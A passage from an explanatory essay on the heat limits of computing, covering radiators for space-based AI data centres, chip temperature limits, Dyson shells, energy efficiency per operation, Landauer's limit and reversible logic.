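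How much radiators slow growth also depends on how much energy it takes to build the rest of the industry. Binder's solar grid has an energy payback time of 10.4 days and could double in 13 days, counting factories. If the rest of a power system in space had the same payback time, adding radiators to Binder's formula would raise the doubling time to about 14 or 15 days for radiators that shed 360 watts per kilogram, 16 days at 175, 20 days at 90 and 70 days at 13. Radiators that shed less than about 110 watts per kilogram would take more energy to make than the rest of the system.

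A power system designed for space could take much less energy to build than Binder's grid, because it would need few batteries in constant sunlight and no long power lines if the factories were beside the panels. Forethought estimates that a panel in a dawn-dusk orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. Binder's plastic film would then generate the energy used to make it in six to nine hours instead of 28. It would need a frame and protection from ultraviolet light, but even if these quadrupled the energy required, the film would generate that much in a day or two. With the other parts so quick to build, radiators could become the slowest part of the power system to copy. At 175 watts per kilogram, the energy used to make them would take several times as long to replace as the energy used to make the collectors.

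Existing solar arrays are much heavier than Binder's film. Forethought estimates that the arrays on SpaceX's Starlink satellites produce about 91 watts per kilogram. If these also took 100 megajoules per kilogram to make, their payback time would be about 13 days, twice that of a radiator that rejects 175 watts per kilogram. Silicon solar cells take much more energy per kilogram to make, so the actual gap is wider. With today's arrays and the radiators that engineers expect to build next, the solar arrays would limit growth before the radiators did.

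Launching the equipment from Earth changes these numbers more than most improvements in radiator design. A Starship burns about 4,500 tonnes of propellant, including roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, to lift 150 tonnes of cargo. Methane releases about 50 megajoules per kilogram, so the launch takes about 330 megajoules per kilogram delivered, more than three times the energy assumed for making the radiator. The payback time of a 175-watt radiator would rise from a week to four weeks, and an industry that bought all its radiators from Earth would need at least about 20 days to double, or about nine months with radiators like the space station's. An industry would have to make its radiators from material already in space, such as lunar or asteroid metal, to reach the doubling times in the table.

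## How hot machines and chips can run

The simplest way to shrink a radiator is to run it hotter. Without a heat pump, it can't be hotter than the machine it serves, and machines tolerate very different temperatures. An AI chip slows down somewhere between 85 and 105 °C, while an aluminium smelter works at about 960 °C.

### AI chips

A chip's radiator can be no hotter than the coolant leaving the chip. Liquid can enter NVIDIA's newest AI chips, Rubin, at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C, according to the company's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. A radiator fed with that liquid would average about 50 °C and emit at most 620 watts per square metre from each face.

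A chip runs much hotter than the liquid cooling it. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that Rubin's transistors reach 85 to 90 °C with coolant at 45 °C. With coolant at 60 °C they would reach about 105 °C, where the chip slows itself to avoid damage. Older chips have lower limits. Dell's *PowerEdge* support note gives 85 °C as the temperature at which NVIDIA's A100 may start to slow. The blogger manishklach, in *GPU Infra Deep Dives*, lists 87 °C for the H100, which shuts off at 90 °C. The same blog describes a chip whose processor sensor read 65 °C while the memory beside it was at 98 °C and already slowing. Data centre operators keep chips well below these limits for speed and reliability, as *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) notes of the older V100.

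IBM cooled a prototype supercomputer at ETH Zurich with 60 °C liquid 16 years before Nvidia's Rubin, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's latest trick for cooling its data center hardware is hot water*. So coolant has not become hotter since, although chips now produce far more heat.

Turyshev warns that his orbital radiator, at 350 K (77 °C), is close to the limit, because each stage between the chip and the panel adds a few degrees. Rubin's transistors run at least 40 °C hotter than the liquid entering the cold plate. With the same gap, a 77 °C radiator would put the transistors near 120 °C. His design therefore needs better cold plates than Rubin's, or chips that tolerate more heat.

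Even if chips tolerated hotter coolant, the radiator might not be any smaller. A hot chip leaks more current and needs a higher voltage, so it uses more energy for the same work. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that Rubin uses 0.213 joules to produce a token (a word or part of a word) with 45 °C coolant, and 0.274 joules with 60 °C coolant. That is 29 percent more heat per token, while each square metre of radiator emits only 20 percent more. For the same output, the hotter system would need about 7 percent more radiator area and 29 percent more solar power.

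Cooling the chips further looks like the better choice. At 25 °C, with the vapour chamber that Gaalema and colleagues propose, the estimated energy use falls to 0.170 joules per token, so the satellite would need a fifth less power than at 45 °C. The radiator would be about the same size, or somewhat larger if it also has to shed heat absorbed from Earth. These figures are all extrapolated from a single published operating point, and the researchers say the estimates need experimental checks. Still, designers of AI satellites seem to have little to gain from hot radiators as long as the chips are silicon.

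### What other components tolerate

Ordinary silicon electronics become unreliable above about 125 °C, according to *Materials for High Temperature Digital Electronics* (Pradhan, Moore and colleagues, 2024). Heat frees electrons in the silicon, and when enough are free, current flows even where a transistor is meant to block it. Building the transistors on an insulating layer raises the limit to roughly 300 °C.

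Silicon carbide holds its electrons more tightly than silicon does, so its circuits can run hotter. At NASA's Glenn Research Center, Neudeck, Chang and Chen ran silicon carbide circuits for more than a year at 500 °C in air, which no semiconductor circuit had done before. *Experimentally Observed Electrical Durability of 4H-SiC JFET ICs* reports tests from 500 to 700 °C, in which failures seemed to begin with thermal stress. *High-temperature operation of III-nitride high-electron-mobility transistors* (2026) cites gallium nitride devices that work at up to 500 °C, and *Nonvolatile Electrochemical Memory at 600C Enabled by Composition Phase Separation* (2024) describes a memory device for 600 °C.

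NASA's year-long test used chips with 175 or more transistors, while an AI chip has tens of billions. NASA's early chips also needed more voltage, current and power than silicon chips that did the same job. Circuits like these could run the sensors and controls of a hot factory, but nobody is close to training an AI model on them.

Solar cells keep working when hot but convert less light to electricity. In figures compiled by Gaalema and colleagues, the efficiency of thin crystalline silicon falls from about 20 percent at 25 °C to 15.5 percent at 85 °C, and that of a silicon cell with a perovskite layer on top falls from about 30 to 25.4 percent. Electric motors usually fail at the insulation around their copper windings, which is rated for 155 or 180 °C in most industrial motors. The strongest permanent magnets weaken in roughly the same range.

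Metals can withstand far higher temperatures. Aluminium loses much of its strength above about 200 °C, but the nickel and cobalt alloys in jet engines work at around 1,000 °C. *Systems Definition Space Based Power Conversion* proposed carrying liquid sodium and potassium through the radiator of an orbiting power station in thin-walled tubes of one such alloy, Haynes 188. Tungsten and graphite stay solid above 3,000 °C. The hottest design in these sources, a gaseous-fuel reactor concept in *Space Solar Power Review* (1989), has a radiator at up to 2,100 K (about 1,830 °C).

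| Component | Rough limit | Watts per square metre at that temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant for AI chips | 45–60 °C | 580–700 |
| Solar cells in orbit | 85 °C | 930 |
| Ordinary silicon electronics | 125 °C | 1,400 |
| Industrial motors | 180 °C | 2,400 |
| Silicon carbide test circuits | 500 °C | 20,000 |
| Jet-engine alloys | 1,000 °C | 150,000 |
| Tungsten and graphite | 2,000 °C or more | 1,500,000 |

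The last column is for one face of a perfect emitter.

### Heat engines and the three-quarters rule

Solar cells turn light directly into electricity, but a nuclear reactor or a mirror that concentrates sunlight produces heat. An engine converts part of that heat into electricity and sheds the rest through a radiator. A colder radiator makes the engine more efficient, which leaves less heat to shed, but it also sheds less heat per square metre. The radiator is therefore smallest at an intermediate temperature.

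Let *H* be the temperature at which heat enters the engine and *C* the temperature of the radiator, both in kelvin. Each square metre sheds heat in proportion to *C*⁴. An ideal engine produces (*H* − *C*) ÷ *C* joules of work for each joule it sheds. Multiplying the two gives:

work per square metre of radiator ∝ *C*³ × (*H* − *C*)

A heat engine produces the most power per unit of radiator area when the radiator's absolute temperature, *C*, is three-quarters of the heat source's, *H*. The ideal efficiency is then 1 − ¾, or 25 percent, whatever the temperatures are. Bucher (1960), in *An Analysis of the Thermodynamic Cycles and Possible Working Fluids*, derived the rule for NASA when engineers there were planning reactor-powered spacecraft. He also found that for a real engine, in which metal vapour drives a turbine, the best ratio stays between 0.75 and 0.80 across a wide range of engine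 losses.

Current reactor designs run hot enough to make good use of this. *A Systems Study of a Stirling Convertor based Space Nuclear* (2019) describes a space power system in which pipes of liquid sodium carry heat from the reactor to the engine at 750 to 800 °C, or about 1,050 K. The table applies the ideal formula to that temperature.

| Radiator temperature | Ideal efficiency | Heat input per kilowatt of electricity | Radiator area per kilowatt of electricity |
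|---|---|---|---|
| 788 K (three-quarters) | 25 percent | 4 kW | 0.14 m² |
| 683 K | 35 percent | 2.9 kW | 0.15 m² |
| 350 K | 67 percent | 1.5 kW | 0.59 m² |

Radiator area changes little near its minimum. Lowering the radiator to 65 percent of the hot-side temperature takes only 10 percent more area per unit of electricity and yields 40 percent more electricity from the same heat. An industry trying to copy itself quickly also has to build the reactors or mirrors that supply the heat, so it would choose a radiator somewhat cooler than the rule gives. Either way, the radiator would be smaller than the one today's chips need to shed a kilowatt, which is about 0.8 square metres if it radiates from both faces.

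### Pumping heat up to a hotter radiator

A refrigerator moves heat from its cold interior to a warmer kitchen, and the same kind of machine could move heat from cool chips to a hot radiator. The electricity it uses also becomes heat that the radiator has to shed.

Let *r* be the radiator's absolute temperature divided by the chips'. An ideal heat pump delivers *r* joules to the radiator for every joule it takes from the chips, so the system's total power use rises by a factor of *r*. Each square metre of radiator sheds *r*⁴ times as much heat as it would at the chips' temperature, so the area needed shrinks by a factor of *r*³. With chips at 323 K, raising the radiator from 323 K to 388 K makes *r* equal to 1.2, which cuts the area by 42 percent and raises the power use by 20 percent.

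Real pumps fall well short of that. *Assessing the Potential of Heat Pumps to Reduce the Radiator Size* (2023) considers a small satellite whose electronics give off 650 watts and which, without a pump, needs a square metre of radiator at 58 °C. By its calculations, a pump with less than about 20 percent of the ideal efficiency would make the radiator larger. Based on the 195 measurements the study collected from heat pumps on the ground, a typical pump that raised the temperature by 60 °C would use one watt for every 2.4 watts of heat it moved and would shrink the radiator by a factor of about 1.4. Typical pumps with a small temperature rise would be worse than having no pump. A pump that another group tested for use in microgravity would save about 15 percent of the area.

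The extra solar panels needed to power a heat pump usually weigh more than the radiator area it saves. Radiators like those in Forethought's cautious design weigh 5.7 kilograms per kilowatt, and solar arrays like Starlink's weigh about 11. For each kilowatt of computing, a typical pump that raises the temperature by 60 °C would save 1.6 kilograms of radiator but require 4.6 kilograms more solar array, not counting the pump's own weight. A perfect pump would save roughly as much weight as it added. Heat pumps would reduce total weight if radiators were as heavy as the space station's, or if solar arrays were much lighter.

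Compressors add to the problem. *A Heat Pump for Space Applications*, from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, considers communication satellites that have no room for larger radiators and names the high mass of commercial compressors as an obstacle. According to the paper, a pump could still be useful because the east and west sides of such a satellite face the Sun for part of each day. A cool radiator works poorly there, but one at 100 °C works almost as well as one on the shaded sides. A pump is most useful where sunlight would otherwise make the radiator too hot for the machine.

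### How hot a panel gets at each distance from the Sun

Take a flat black panel that always faces the Sun, with solar cells on the front and computers on the back that use all the electricity. Everything it absorbs becomes heat, and it radiates this heat from both faces. Its temperature settles where the two flows are equal:

temperature⁴ = sunlight per square metre ÷ (2 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)

At Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, and the panel settles at 331 K, or 58 °C. Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance, so the panel's temperature falls with the square root of the distance. At Mercury's average distance, the panel settles at about 530 K, or 260 °C.

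Silicon chips can work on a solar panel at 58 °C if the panel spreads their heat as well as the vapour chamber that Gaalema and colleagues propose, so a satellite near Earth would not need a separate radiator. Insulating the panel's front from its back works even better, because the solar cells on the front can run hotter than the chips on the back need to. In Gaalema and colleagues' near-ideal calculation for orbits around Earth, the front is at 84 to 88 °C and the back at 17 to 24 °C.

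Neither method is enough near Mercury. Silicon chips fail well below 260 °C. If silicon's efficiency kept falling at the rate measured up to 85 °C, a solar cell that converts 20 percent of light at room temperature would convert only about 2 percent at 260 °C. A panel could stay at 331 K (58 °C) by reflecting 85 percent of the sunlight, but it would then collect no more power than at Earth's distance. The alternative is a small collector with a separate radiator held edge-on to the Sun. Moving closer to the Sun saves collector area but not radiator area, because a radiator at a given temperature sheds the same amount of heat everywhere.

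| Distance from the Sun | Flat panel radiating from both faces | Complete shell |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury (0.39 times Earth's) | 532 K (259 °C) | 633 K (360 °C) |
| Venus (0.72) | 389 K (116 °C) | 463 K (190 °C) |
| Earth (1) | 331 K (58 °C) | 394 K (121 °C) |
| Mars (1.52) | 268 K (−5 °C) | 319 K (46 °C) |

### A complete shell around the Sun

The last column is for a Dyson sphere, a shell or dense swarm of collectors that captures all of a star's light. It is hotter than a single panel because radiation from its inner face lands on the Sun or another part of the shell. Only the outer face sheds heat, so the temperature rises by a factor of the fourth root of 2, or 1.19. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a complete shell settles at 394 K, too hot for today's AI chips. Extra radiators would not help, because the Sun's whole output has to pass through a sphere of that size, and 394 K is the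 lowest temperature at which such a sphere can radiate it.

A bigger shell runs cooler. A shell 1.7 times as far from the Sun as Earth is would settle at 300 K and have three times the area of one at Earth's distance.

The astronomer Jason Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, asked how large a shell should be if its purpose is to compute. He assumed ideal computers that work at the Landauer limit, the least heat that a computer can release when it erases one bit of information. This minimum is proportional to absolute temperature, so colder computers can erase more bits with the same energy. His formula for the number of bits erased each second is:

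rate = (4/3) × *L* ÷ (*k* × *T* × ln 2) × (1 − *T* ÷ *T*★)

*L* is the star's power output, *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the shell's temperature and *T*★ is the star's. The last bracket is the ideal efficiency of an engine running between the star and the shell. The factor of 4/3 appears because radiation carries away a third more entropy than the same heat would by flowing into a body at the same temperature.

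A shell around the Sun at 394 K could erase about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second, and one at 300 K about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷. The cooler shell has three times the area but can do only about a third more computation. Wright finds that the rate for large shells grows with the fourth root of their mass, so doubling the mass adds about 20 percent.

Very cold shells would have to be extremely large. *Slysh haloes* (2026) gives the radiator area needed to shed one watt as about 0.001 square metres at 300 K, 11 at 30 K and 425 at 12 K. Halving the temperature halves the heat from each erased bit but cuts the heat that each square metre sheds by a factor of sixteen, so each square metre can support only an eighth as many erasures. Wright therefore concludes that the best use of mass is generally a small, hot sphere, and that a civilisation with little material should put it as close to the star as its machines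 can stand.

A flat panel carrying chips that must stay below 85 °C can orbit the Sun no closer than about 0.86 times Earth's distance. A panel that could work at 500 °C could orbit at 0.18 times Earth's distance, where each square metre would receive thirty times as much sunlight as near Earth. Heat-tolerant computers would therefore be very useful to anyone short of material, even though the minimum heat released per erased bit would be more than twice as high at 500 °C as at 85 °C.

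Wright also tested the "Matrioshka brain", a set of nested shells in which each one runs on the waste heat of the shell inside it. At the Landauer limit, inner shells move some of the work inwards but don't increase the total number of bits erased, which depends only on the temperatures of the star and the outermost shell. If the engines are less than ideal, inner shells reduce the total.

His result is different for machines whose output depends on the energy they use and not on their temperature. Each shell can then use nearly all the star's energy again. Wright calculates that five nested shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K could together do work equal to 3.56 times the star's output, compared with at most one times for a single shell. He acknowledges that today's chips, which release far more heat than the Landauer limit, are closer to this case. But the gain would be hard to achieve,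 because the 10 K shell would be about 1,500 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. The 1,000 K shell would have less than 1 percent of the area of the 300 K shell, but everything in it would have to work at a higher temperature than any at which NASA has tested its circuits.

### Hot factories and cool computers

The heat from an aluminium smelter at 960 °C could leave through a radiator nearly as hot, which would emit about 150 times as much per square metre as one at 350 K. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) sizes a space settlement's radiators as if all its electricity turned into heat at 300 K, but notes that any manufacturing heat captured at the temperature of the process would need less radiator area. Capturing that heat takes heat exchangers, pumps and materials that can survive contact with the hot process. Some factory heat would still have to leave at lower temperatures,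 because motors and control electronics can't run as hot as a furnace.

Hot radiators would also quickly emit as much energy as it took to make them. A panel at 1,000 K emits about 100,000 watts per square metre from its two faces. Even if it weighed ten times as much per square metre as Forethought's cautious design, and took the same 100 megajoules per kilogram to make, it would emit as much energy as it took to make in about ten hours, compared with a week for the cooler panel. Making radiators for smelters and power plants would therefore hardly slow an industry that doubled every month.

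Computers run cooler than furnaces and engines, so they need more radiator area to shed the same amount of heat in space. If a space industry shed nine-tenths of its heat at 1,000 K from furnaces and engines, and the remaining tenth at 330 K from chips, the chips would need about nine-tenths of the total radiator area.

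## How much computation a watt of heat allows

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a limit on heat also limits computing. That limit depends on how many operations chips perform per joule. Today's best chips perform about 19 trillion simple operations per joule. Conventional designs could probably do a few hundred times better, and the laws of thermodynamics would allow several hundred thousand times better.

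### Operations per joule in 2026

AI chips mostly do floating-point operations, which are additions and multiplications of numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. A chip that performs one operation per second for each watt it draws performs one operation per joule. A chip's operations per joule depend heavily on how many bits each number uses. A 4-bit number can have only 16 values, but that is precise enough for much of an AI model's work.

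NVIDIA rates its Rubin chip at 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, or 4 quadrillion 16-bit ones. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts its power draw at roughly 1.8 kilowatts, so the chip does about 19 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, or 2.2 trillion 16-bit ones. NVIDIA also advertises 50 quadrillion operations per second, but that figure includes operations the chip skips by treating some numbers as zero.

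A data centre also powers networks, ordinary processors and cooling. In NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt site, 40,000 Rubin chips perform 1.4 × 10²¹ 4-bit operations per second, or 14 trillion per joule for the whole building. That may be optimistic, because Epoch AI estimates that data centres built around the previous generation of chips draw 2.44 times as much power at peak load as the AI chips alone. At that ratio, a Rubin site would perform 8 trillion operations per joule.

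These figures all assume that chips run at full speed, which they seldom do. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a chatbot reply takes about 100 trillion operations and 0.6 watt-hours, or about 2,200 joules. At NVIDIA's rate, that many operations would take only 7 joules. Ostrovsky's estimate includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, and many replies come from older chips. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data, so better memory and software could get more work from each joule without more efficient arithmetic.

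Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) says leading chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, which would double efficiency about every two years. But it also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to 29 percent a year. In its example, NVIDIA's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of 32 percent a year. Google's newest chips have twice the performance per watt of the previous generation, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*.

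Much of the recent gain comes from using shorter numbers. With 16-bit numbers, NVIDIA's H100 of 2022 performed 1.4 trillion operations per joule, and Meta's MTIA chip had reached 2.1 trillion by the time of Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Rubin performs only slightly more, 2.2 trillion, though its designers were focusing on 4-bit and 8-bit work. Epoch AI thinks the numbers can get little or no shorter, so future gains will have to come mainly from circuits that waste less energy.

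### Where the heat comes from

A chip represents a 1 by charging a wire and the transistors attached to it, and a 0 by letting the charge drain away. Each cycle of charging and draining releases heat in proportion to the capacitance (how much charge they hold per volt) and to the square of the voltage.

The table gives typical energy requirements from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips. A femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

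| Step | Energy (femtojoules) |
|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1–100 |
| One 16-bit operation | 150 |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 600 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5,000 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000–10,000 |

Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80,000 femtojoules, more than 500 times the energy needed to use it once. Chips save energy by reusing each number many times before fetching another. Even so, an H100 at full speed uses about 700 femtojoules per 16-bit operation, nearly five times the energy of the arithmetic alone.

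Shrinking transistors has not reduced the capacitance of a centimetre of on-chip wire, which has stayed about the same since at least 2007, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire. Shorter numbers help here too, because there are fewer bits to move. Rubin can store an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in about 3 bits each (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*). In early tests, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation at ordinary speeds, and about four times as many when each user received 200 tokens a second.

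Transistors also leak a little current when they are off. Ho and colleagues calculate that the 80 billion transistors in an H100 would leak 520 watts if each leaked as much as older designs. In the laboratory, modern transistors, in which the gate wraps around the channel it controls, can leak tens of thousands of times less. Leakage in working AI chips is probably well above that level, because designers accept some in return for speed.

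### How far conventional chips can improve

Ho and colleagues estimated the best efficiency that conventional chips could ever reach. They left leakage out as too small to matter and added up the other two costs:

energy per operation = energy per switch × number of switches + capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²

The estimate of the number of switches is based on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. The circuit needs about 300 transistors, and typically only a tenth of them switch at a time, so the minimum is 30 switches. The upper end is 3,000 because real chips also need control circuits. The assumed voltage falls from today's 0.7 volts to between 0.6 and 0.1. Charging a wire at 0.1 volts would take about a fiftieth of the energy it takes now. In theory a transistor could work at 0.036 volts, but it would then pass only about four times as much current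 when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the saving.

Drawing values at random from all these ranges gave a typical limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, uncertain by about a factor of five either way. Ho and colleagues assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so the limit for 16-bit operations is a sixteenth as high, 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule. In 2023 this was 207 times the efficiency of the H100.

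Rubin's 16-bit efficiency is still about 130 times below the limit. For 4-bit numbers the gap is about 240 times, because Rubin does only about nine times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones, not sixteen. Closing these gaps would take seven or eight doublings, or 15 to 20 years at 30 to 40 percent a year. According to DataCenterNews, AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in AI chips, has a scenario in which computation per watt rises twentyfold between 2024 and 2030. That would be about 65 percent a year, but it relies on projections for products that don't exist yet.

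Chip makers have had little financial reason to make chips as energy-efficient as possible. Ho and colleagues estimate that the electricity to run an H100 for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price in 2023. Lower voltages save energy but make transistors slower, so a company paying $30,000 for a chip would rather run it fast. An economy that could make chips cheaply but had reached a limit on heat would do better to build more of them and run them slowly.

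The estimate covers only conventional digital chips. It excludes optical links between components, analogue circuits, chips that compute in memory, and reversible computing, which recovers energy that ordinary chips lose as heat.

### The least heat from an erased bit

Any machine that discards information must release some heat, whatever it is made of. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived the minimum in 1961, and the argument needs only a few steps:

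- A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states. Erasing it means resetting it to 0 whatever it held, which leaves one.
- Entropy is Boltzmann's constant, *k*, multiplied by the natural logarithm of the number of possible states. Erasure therefore lowers the bit's entropy by *k* × ln 2.
- Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much.
- Heat released into surroundings at temperature *T* raises their entropy by the heat divided by *T*.

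So:

heat per erased bit ≥ *k* × *T* × ln 2

Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at 300 K releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, or about 3 zeptojoules. Carlsmith (2020) notes in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain* that the principle has attracted some controversy but that most physicists accept it. A 2012 experiment with a microscopic particle that could sit in either of two energy wells supported the principle.

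A Rubin data centre releases about 71 femtojoules of heat per 4-bit operation, 25 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. But each operation takes in two 4-bit numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least 4 bits. The heat released is about 6 million times the minimum for erasing 4 bits.

Ordinary circuits erase more than 4 bits per multiplication because they also discard their intermediate results. The multiplier in Ho and colleagues' estimate contains about 64 logic gates. If each gate erases one bit per multiplication, the minimum rises to 64 bits and the gap shrinks to a factor of about 390,000. Operations on longer numbers erase more bits, and Carlsmith's figures imply that current circuits erase several hundred in an 8-bit operation.

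A reliable bit also needs more energy than the minimum. Heat makes electrons move at random, and the chance that they push a bit over an energy barrier *E* is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*). With a barrier of *kT* ln 2, that chance is one half, so the bit would store nothing. For an error rate of one in 10²⁵, the barrier has to be about 80 times higher. An H100 switches transistors roughly 10¹⁹ times a second, so even at that rate it would make an error every week or so. Conventional chips lose all of the barrier energy as heat each time a transistor switches.

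### Why colder chips don't escape the limit

The minimum heat released by erasing a bit is proportional to temperature, so a chip at 4 K could in principle erase a bit with 75 times less heat than one at 300 K. But a refrigerator would have to move that heat from the chip to surroundings at about 300 K. Even an ideal refrigerator multiplies the heat by the ratio of the two temperatures, which is also 75, so the saving is exactly cancelled.

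At the Landauer limit, the work of an ideal refrigerator cancels the energy saved by running a chip colder, whatever the chip's temperature. The minimum energy therefore depends on the temperature of the surroundings that finally receive the heat. Real refrigerators need several times the ideal work, so very cold chips would use more energy overall unless the cold also made their circuits far more efficient. Milder cooling still saves energy in today's chips because they operate so far above the limit. Deep space provides cold surroundings, but a radiator has to be enormous to shed heat at low temperatures.

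### Computing with 100 terawatts

If a government allowed computers to release 100 terawatts of heat on Earth, five times the power the world uses now, the planet would eventually warm by about 0.17 °C. The table shows how many 4-bit operations per second that much heat would allow.

| Technology | Operations per joule | Operations per second at 100 terawatts | Doublings beyond today |
|---|---|---|---|
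| Rubin data centres | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | – |
| Limit of conventional chips | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 4.7 × 10²⁹ | 8 |
| 64 reliable switches per operation, no wires | 6.5 × 10¹⁶ | 6.5 × 10³⁰ | 12 |
| Landauer limit, 64 bits erased | 5.4 × 10¹⁸ | 5.4 × 10³² | 19 |
| Landauer limit, 4 bits erased | 8.7 × 10¹⁹ | 8.7 × 10³³ | 23 |

Reaching the limit of conventional chips would increase computation more than raising the heat allowance from 100 to 1,000 terawatts, which would add only 3.3 doublings. The last two rows are thermodynamic limits, and no one has a design for a conventional computer that would come close to them.

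AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If that capacity kept doubling every year, it would reach the 100-terawatt allowance in about 12 years. If chip efficiency improved by 40 percent a year, chips would by then be about 50 times as efficient as today's, still well short of the conventional limit. Once the allowance was used up, computing could grow only as fast as efficiency improved, so its doubling time would lengthen from months to about two years.

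If computation doubled every month, it would use up the heat allowance in a year. The eight doublings of efficiency left in conventional chips would add only eight months, and only if human or AI engineers could design and build several new generations of chips in that time.

### The brain's 20 watts

A human brain uses 10 to 20 watts, which gives a way to estimate how many brains' worth of thinking a heat budget could support. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. His main method starts with the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, that is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

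Some neural-network models of single neurons suggest that matching the brain's abilities might take far more computation, around 10²¹ operations per second. Carlsmith puts the chance that it takes more than that at under 10 percent. The requirement could also be below 10¹³, because the brain's signals are noisy and partly redundant. The table uses today's 14 trillion operations per joule and assumes that 4-bit numbers are precise enough.

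| Operations per second to match a brain | Power needed today | Brain equivalents on 100 terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.7 watts | 140 trillion |
| 10¹⁵ | 71 watts | 1.4 trillion |
| 10¹⁷ | 7 kilowatts | 14 billion |
| 10²¹ | 71 megawatts | 1.4 million |

If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, today's best data centres would be within a factor of four of its efficiency, and 100 terawatts would support about 170 brain equivalents for every living person. If it performs 10¹⁷, the same power would support fewer than two per person. Uncertainty about the brain therefore matters far more than uncertainty about chips. These figures also assume that chips are always busy and have enough memory, so the real numbers would be lower.

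Landauer's limit gives a rough check on the highest estimates of the brain's computation. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts is enough to erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If the brain worked like an ordinary computer using 8-bit numbers, it could do at most about 10²¹ operations a second, or about 10¹⁹ if it erased as many bits per operation as current multiplier circuits. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more than these bounds, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. The brain may not do anything resembling such operations, and Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, told him that some of its processes might be nearly reversible.

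## Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information. A computer that erased almost nothing could in principle release far less heat per operation if it ran slowly. Its owners could then do more computation within a fixed heat allowance by running more chips at lower speeds, but doubling the number of chips would increase total computation by only 41 percent. The best reversible test chip so far uses about 30 percent less energy than an ordinary one.

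### Logic that can run backwards

An AND gate takes two bits and gives a 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from three of the four possible inputs, so the gate destroys information. If all four inputs are equally likely, they carry 2 bits and the output carries only 0.81, so the gate loses about 1.2 bits. Landauer's limit, derived in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), implies that the gate must release at least 3.4 zeptojoules of heat per operation at room temperature.

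In a reversible gate, every output corresponds to exactly one input. Tommaso Toffoli's gate takes three bits, A, B and C, and outputs three. It leaves A and B unchanged and flips C if A and B are both 1.

| A, B | AND gate | Toffoli gate, C = 0 | Toffoli gate, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

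The Toffoli gate gives a different output for each of its eight possible inputs, and applying it twice restores the original bits. The third output bit is the AND of the other two inputs if C starts at 0, and the opposite (NAND) if C starts at 1. NAND gates alone can make up any digital circuit. In *Conservative Logic*, Fredkin and Toffoli (1982) described a gate that swaps two bits when a third is 1, which can also be used to build any digital circuit. They also sketched a computer made of frictionless billiard balls, whose collisions would carry out the logic without losing any energy.

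Reversible gates leave a trail of intermediate results. Landauer thought the gates would only postpone the heat, because a computer would eventually have to erase the trail to free its memory. Charles Bennett found a way around this in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973). The computer works out the answer, copies it into blank memory and then runs the whole calculation backwards, which Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* compares to a hiker retracing their steps. This clears the intermediate results, so only the input and the answer remain.

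A computation's output still takes up memory, but very little. A chatbot reply that takes 100 trillion operations to produce might be a few hundred words long, or fewer than 100,000 bits. Erasing the reply could release less than a femtojoule of heat, while producing it today releases about 2,200 joules.

### Moving charge slowly

Reversible logic does not save energy by itself. An ordinary chip sets a wire to 1 by suddenly connecting it to the power supply, which drives current through the transistor's resistance. Half the energy drawn from the supply turns into heat as the wire charges, and the other half when it discharges.

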